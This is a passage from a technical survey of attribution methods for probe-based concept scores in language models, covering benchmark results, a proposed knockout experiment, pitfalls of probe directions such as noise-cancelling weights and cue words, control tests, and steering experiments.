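Arras and colleagues did not test integrated gradients or knockout. They left out integrated gradients because, without a known answer, there is no good way to choose its baseline and number of steps.

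### The 2026 benchmark

Arora and colleagues tested many of these methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of task and model. The target is a difference between two logits, and the methods rank attention heads and MLPs instead of words. The researchers keep the activations of the highest-ranked components and replace the others with activations from a different prompt. They then measure the fraction of the original logit difference that remains, averaged over different numbers of kept components. The fraction can exceed 1 because some of the replaced components had been lowering the right answer's logit relative to the other one.

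Arora and colleagues added a second measure, compactness, which rewards methods for preserving the right answer with very few components. These are the averages on the validation data:

| Method | Logit difference kept | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Learned ranking (Matryoshka Attribution) | 2.06 | 0.48 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
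| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Gradient times input | 0.46 | 0.15 |

Integrated gradients does far better here than in BERT, partly because each prompt comes with a natural comparison prompt to use as the baseline. The number of steps also made a large difference. Going from 5 to 10 steps raised the score from 0.82 to 1.30, while 30 steps gave 1.29.

The learned method did much better than the others on the first measure, but it was trained on interventions much like the ones in the test. It also produces one ranking for a whole task. A reviewer with a single flagged conversation needs a ranking of the words in that conversation, which would require a different kind of learned method.

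Ranking components by the effect of replacing each one alone gave an average of about 1.15 on the first measure, below AttnLRP's 1.32. As with leave-one-out in BERT, testing parts individually, though more direct, did not produce the best ranking for removing many of them together.

Holding attention weights fixed can also make RelP perform poorly. On the task about John and Mary, where the second "John" redirects attention, RelP scored 0.25 in GPT-2 Small, about the same as a random ranking. A version that also includes queries and keys, which lets attention change, scored 1.41. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, including them lowered the score from 1.11 to 0.41, so letting attention change does not reliably improve the results, even on a task that depends on such changes.

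### An experiment on concept scores

All of these comparisons used logits. No study seems to have compared gradients, relevance propagation, knockout and value norms on the same concept directions. The closest work on a language model is by Popovič and Färber, who compared TokenScore with two simpler methods on a probe and judged the results by reading examples. Ismail and colleagues compared gradients with masking for concepts in a protein model, but did not include relevance propagation or value norms.

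The experiment itself would be fairly simple:

1. Write a few hundred prompts for each of several concepts. Each contains one cue, such as an insult, at a known position, followed by at least 20 neutral words.
2. Make a matched version of each prompt by replacing the cue with a neutral expression of the same number of tokens.
3. Compute concept directions from separate texts, at several layers, in at least one GPT-2 model and one Llama model.
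4. Measure s at the last token of both versions. Keep the pairs whose scores differ clearly, since any difference must come from the cue.
5. Run every attribution method on the version with the cue.
6. Hide each token in turn from all later positions and record the drop in s.
7. For each method, record how highly it ranks the cue, its rank correlation with the drops from step 6, and its deletion score measured on s.
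8. Repeat steps 5 to 7 with random directions of the same length as w.

Knockouts take less compute with a concept target than with logits. If each run blocks a token in every layer, the concept score at any layer and along any direction is one dot product with that run's activations. With 300 prompts of 50 tokens each, 15,000 short runs would cover all the directions in one model. The backward methods need a separate backward pass for each direction and layer.

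The average embedding would be a fairer baseline here for both integrated gradients and RelP. They should not use the matched prompt, because the cue would then automatically rank first.

The rank correlation also needs care, because most words in a prompt have almost no effect and their ranking is mostly noise. Jantsch and colleagues had this problem when they compared their method with real interventions on 1,024 attention heads. The rank correlation was 0.39 over all heads but 0.905 among the heads with a real effect. It would be better to report both figures and to set the threshold for a real effect from the knockouts alone.

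Single knockouts understate the effect of cues that occur more than once, so the experiment should include some prompts with a repeated cue. A measure from Cohen-Wang and colleagues suits these prompts well. They remove many random subsets of the text, add up the attributions of the remaining words each time, and calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the model's actual output. They used the probability of a response as the output, but s could be used instead. Other prompts should contain a cue that works mainly by redirecting attention, as a negation might.

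Random directions provide two checks on a method. First, the cue should usually rank much lower along a random direction than along the concept direction. If it doesn't, the method may just be finding conspicuous words. Second, a good method should track the knockout effects about as well for a random direction as for the concept direction, because earlier tokens affect the activation along both. Value norms would always fail the first check because they give the same ranking for every direction.

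The possible results would point to different methods:

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| CP-LRP finds the cue as often as AttnLRP and is closer to knockout | CP-LRP as the default |
| AttnLRP does better, but only on cues that redirect attention | Running both and examining the words on which they disagree |
| Integrated gradients does as well as either, and changing the baseline makes little difference | Integrated gradients, which needs no special rules for each model |
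| Direct contributions from the last few layers find the cue as often as CP-LRP | Direct contributions, since the signal mostly travels in one step |
| Value norms do as well as the methods that use w | None of them, because the cues were too conspicuous and the prompts need to be harder |
| Only knockout finds the cue reliably | A fast method to choose candidates, followed by knockout of each one |

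Knockout is the reference for the rank correlation, so it can be compared with the other methods only on the planted cues and the deletion scores. The ranking of methods might also differ between GPT-2 and Llama, as it did for verbs. If so, no single default method would be justified, and anyone monitoring a new type of model would have to repeat at least the planted-cue test on it.

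## Whether the attribution reflects the concept or the probe

An attribution can divide the concept score among the tokens correctly and still misrepresent the concept, because the probe's direction w is trained only to separate two sets of texts. If other directions separate them about as well, or if part of w only cancels noise, some tokens will receive attribution because of the probe rather than the concept.

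### Different directions, similar accuracy

Two probes can give every text the same score but attribute that score differently across tokens. Suppose there is a direction r such that r · h = 0 for every text's activation h. The probe directions w and w + r then give every text the same score. But if one token contributes 5 to r · h and another contributes −5, switching from w to w + r raises the first token's share of the score by 5 and lowers the second's by 5. Most probe training penalises long weight vectors, which removes r in this extreme case. The penalty is less reliable at removing r when activations vary slightly along it and there are few training examples.

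Directions for the same concept often differ greatly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu et al., 2026) studied which side Llama-3.1-8B follows when the system prompt and the user give conflicting instructions, and used the activation at the prompt's last token to predict the outcome. At its best layer, the difference of means was 81% accurate, a logistic probe 92%, and a difference of means corrected for within-class covariance 97%. The average cosine similarity between the difference of means and its corrected version was 0.022, close to the roughly 0.012 expected of two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The two most similar directions had a cosine similarity of 0.296.

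Even probes of the same kind can point in different directions. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes ten toxicity probes trained on different sets of 500 examples from the same source. Their average pairwise cosine similarity was 0.25.

Such low cosines can exaggerate the disagreement. In the data for *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), activations had 8,192 entries but varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions. An ordinary cosine counts all dimensions equally, including thousands that hardly affect the score. A cosine weighted by the covariance of the activations predicted how well a probe would work on a different kind of truthfulness data with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

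However, a high weighted cosine shows only that two probes agree about whole texts. The weighted cosine of w and w + r would be exactly 1, although their attributions differ. Comparing the token attributions directly is therefore better.

### Weights that cancel noise

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explained the second problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal, so the best classifier has weights of 1 and −1. The second weight is as large as the first, even though the second sensor records no brain signal.

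Another of their examples also applies to activations with two entries. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). Within each class, the variances are 1.02 and 0.15, and the covariance is −0.30. The difference of means points along (1, 0), while the best linear classifier points along (1, 2). If both classes are Gaussian and equally common, classifying along the first direction is about 93% accurate, and along the second about 99%. The more accurate direction has its larger weight on the second entry, which has the same average in both classes.

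Now suppose the concept is toxicity, and the variation within each class comes from talk about football. Football talk raises the second entry and lowers the first by twice as much. At the readout position of one toxic text, a head copies these vectors from three words:

| Source token | Copied vector | Share under the difference of means, (1, 0) | Share under the probe, (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
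| idiot | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| referee | (−0.8, 0) | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| whistle | (0, 0.4) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.7 | 1.5 |

"Whistle" receives more than half as much credit as the insult under the probe, although the word adds nothing along the direction in which toxic and harmless texts differ. This credit offsets the effect of "referee". The attribution is still correct, since removing the vector copied from "whistle" would lower the probe's score by exactly 0.8.

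The probe can be a better target than the difference of means. If a single word had copied both parts of the football signal, (−0.8, 0.4), its share would have been zero with the probe but −0.8 with the difference of means, as if the word were evidence against toxicity. Noise cancellation is therefore most misleading when the noise and its correction come from different tokens.

Haufe and colleagues also give a formula for converting a probe's weights into an activation pattern, the direction in which the activations change as the probe's score changes. Up to scale, the pattern is

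a = Σ_h w,

where Σ_h is the covariance of the activations over both classes together. In the football example, it turns (1, 2) into (2.67, 0), which is the direction of the difference of means. The same thing happens in real models. According to *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the pattern and the difference of means had a median cosine of 0.99 across 150 probes. The median cosine between the pattern and the probe's own weights was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

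In theory, the gap can be even larger. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that represents a feature can be almost perpendicular to the one that detects it. This is impossible if both vectors must have lengths close to 1.

The pattern can't replace w when a reviewer wants to explain an alarm, because the alarm depends on w · h. The difference of means may also be a poor detector. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The best had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means had 0.60 to 0.89. Attributing both scores is a sensible compromise. If a word matters only to the probe's score, the probe may be using it to cancel noise.

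### Agreement between independent probes

One way to address these problems is to train several probes on separate data and trust only the tokens on which they agree. With enough data, independent probes can lead to the same conclusions. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) trained part-of-speech probes for Pythia-410M on two separate halves of a dataset, each with about 88,000 words. Curves calculated from the two sets of probe weights had a median rank correlation of 0.93.

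Averaging the probes also takes little compute. The shares from integrated gradients and relevance propagation are linear in w, so a single attribution of the average of ten directions gives the average of their ten attributions. Separate attributions are necessary only to see how much each token's share varies across probes.

But agreement between probes shows only that the result isn't due to chance differences between them. In the football example, more data would bring every probe closer to (1, 2), and the share each gives "whistle" closer to 0.8. Probes trained on the same kind of text also share its biases. Agreement is more convincing when the probes are trained on different datasets and the difference of means gives similar results.

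### Entangled and correlated concepts

A probe may detect the right concept even when the parts of the model that most influence its score also affect other concepts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using 382,459 artificially generated English sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. Each sentence was labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They used Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with several kinds of sparse autoencoder.

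For each concept, they chose the autoencoder feature whose activation correlated best with the label, set it to five times its maximum activation, and used probes on the final layer to measure how every concept changed. Selectivity is the effect on the intended concept divided by the sum of the effects on the others. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and autoencoder, so the combined side effects were larger than the intended effect.

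In a second version, Mueller and colleagues chose the features by gradient times input, with a probe's logit as the target. These features generally had much larger effects on the concepts but slightly lower selectivity. The paper shows this comparison as heatmaps without separate selectivity scores, so the size of the drop is unclear. The larger effects are partly to be expected, because the method selects features for their influence on a final-layer probe and the experiment also measures the results with final-layer probes.

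A gradient from a toxicity probe identifies the words that most affect the probe's score, but those words may also affect other concepts. Repeating the attribution on the same text for a few other concepts, such as anger or informality, would show whether a word is specific to toxicity.

Correlations in the training data make the problem worse. Mueller and colleagues varied how often positive sentiment co-occurred with scientific topics, then tested the probes on sentences where the two were unrelated. The probes got worse only when the correlation exceeded about 0.5. A test set with the same correlation as the training set would have hidden the decline. If most negative reviews in a training set are about horror films, a sentiment probe may rely on the word "vampire" and still do well on held-out reviews. Paired datasets such as ParaDetox reduce this risk.

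### Cue words

A toxicity heatmap may highlight "idiot" because the model represents the word as an insult, or because the probe learned that texts containing it are usually labelled "toxic", and the heatmap looks the same in both cases.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, found that single words can account for much of what looks like an abstract concept. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 autoencoder features that differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature, such as "wait", into the web text, which raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features.

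That range includes small effects and uses each feature's strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of features showed a large effect.

Another language model then examined 248 of the features that had not responded. For each feature, it wrote texts that activated the feature without containing any reasoning, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not activate it. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. The standard was demanding, since the examining model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples for each feature.

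These percentages may not apply to probes. Ma and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty in an autoencoder favours a stable cue word over the many different forms that reasoning can take, and an ordinary probe has no such penalty. The lexical test of TokenScore also found little sign of simple word matching in a relation probe. But a similar experiment works for any probe. For "idiot", it needs four kinds of sentence:

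| | Insult | No insult |
|---|---|---|
| With the word | "You are an idiot." | "The dictionary lists idiot as a noun." |
| Without the word | "You have the brains of a turnip." | "The dictionary lists table as a noun." |

If the score is high for both sentences in the top row and low for both in the bottom row, the probe responds to the word. If the score is high only in the left column, the activation contains something closer to the concept of an insult. A real test would need many sentences and several different insults in each cell.

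### What each control rules out

The following controls address different explanations for a plausible heatmap:

| Control | Warning sign | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of the same length as w | The same words rank highest | The method highlights conspicuous words for any target |
| Probes trained on shuffled labels | Accuracy above chance, or the same words rank highest | The training procedure creates the pattern without the concept |
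| Probes trained on a model with randomised weights | Similar accuracy and a similar heatmap | The words alone explain the result, without anything the model has learned |
| Paraphrases that remove the cue word | The score falls although the concept is still present | The probe depends on that word |
| Editing the credited tokens and measuring s again | The score hardly changes | The attribution is wrong about the score |

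Activations vary mostly along a few dimensions, so a random direction of the same length usually produces much smaller differences between texts. Random directions therefore need rescaling before one compares the sizes of the shares, but not before one compares the rankings of tokens.

Shuffling the labels can't show whether a probe relies on cue words. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues shuffled their labels, accuracy fell to between 49.4% and 49.8%, so their probes had not simply memorised the examples. However, a classifier given no activations, only the type of conflict and the style and arrangement of the instructions, was 80% accurate. Shuffling could not have revealed that these surface features predict the labels, because it breaks that link too. For a toxicity probe, the equivalent comparison would be a classifier that sees only which words occur in the text.

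Randomising the model's weights tells us more about whether the probe relies on particular words. The probe has to be retrained on the randomised model, because the old w has no meaning there. Belinkov reviews several studies in which probes recovered a lot of information from randomised models. An untrained transformer still carries some information about each token through the residual stream, so a probe could learn to recognise "idiot" from it.

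Editing the credited tokens tests the attribution method but not the probe. In the football example, replacing "whistle" would lower the score as predicted, so the test would appear to succeed. Paraphrases and a comparison with the difference of means are better ways to find this kind of fault in the probe.

### Whether the model uses the direction

All five controls concern why the score is high, which may be enough for a reviewer who only wants to know what set off an alarm. But showing that a token raised the score does not show that the model uses the direction. For instance, Palit and colleagues removed toxicity features, which changed the score but not the most likely next token.

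To test for use, one has to change the activation along w and measure what the model does next. The smallest change that gives the activation a new score s′ is

h′ = h + (s′ − s) w / ‖w‖².

Everything perpendicular to w stays the same.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, used this kind of change to study how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B answer multiple-choice questions. Probes could identify the winning option right after the model had read the last option. But replacing the part of the activation that the probes read at that point with the same part from a prompt with a different answer hardly changed the output. The replacement had a strong effect only at the last token before the answer. An attribution of the probe's score at the earlier position could correctly identify the words that made an option win, even though the output hardly depended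 on the signal there.

The model may use the concept even if the result is negative, because w may be the wrong direction for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker found that adding the best truthfulness probe's direction to the activations changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as adding the difference of means did. They had matched the two directions for their effect on unrelated text. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well.

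The instruction experiment had a similar result. In a test with four kinds of conflict, Llama normally followed the system prompt 13.2% of the time. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this only to 15.6%. Adding the average of four logistic probes, one for each kind of conflict, raised it to 53.0%. The difference of means and an average of several probes are therefore worth testing before one concludes that the model does not use the concept.

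A positive result needs a control too, because any large push can change the output. Sadeghi and Becker pushed three models towards a direction for "unknown" on questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently. This raised the share of these questions that the models declined to answer by 18 to 44 percentage points. A random direction with the same effect on unrelated text raised it by only 1 to 9 points.

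The opposite experiment removes the concept. In one version that Belinkov describes, researchers repeatedly trained a probe and removed its direction until no linear probe could find the property. Removing an easily detected property did not always affect the model's predictions much. In an earlier experiment on grammatical number, changing activations along a probe's gradient improved the model's choice of verb forms, so some probes find directions that models use.

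Combining a token edit with a change along w could connect the two questions. Suppose replacing the insult in the harassment report lowers the probability of "removed" from 0.6 to 0.1. One can then rerun the edited text, using the formula to restore the original concept score. If the probability rises to 0.5, most of the insult's effect on the next word passes through this direction. If it stays at 0.1, the insult raised the score but probably affected the output by another route. The test could still miss some of the direction's role, because the edit also changes the signal at other positions, which later layers can use.
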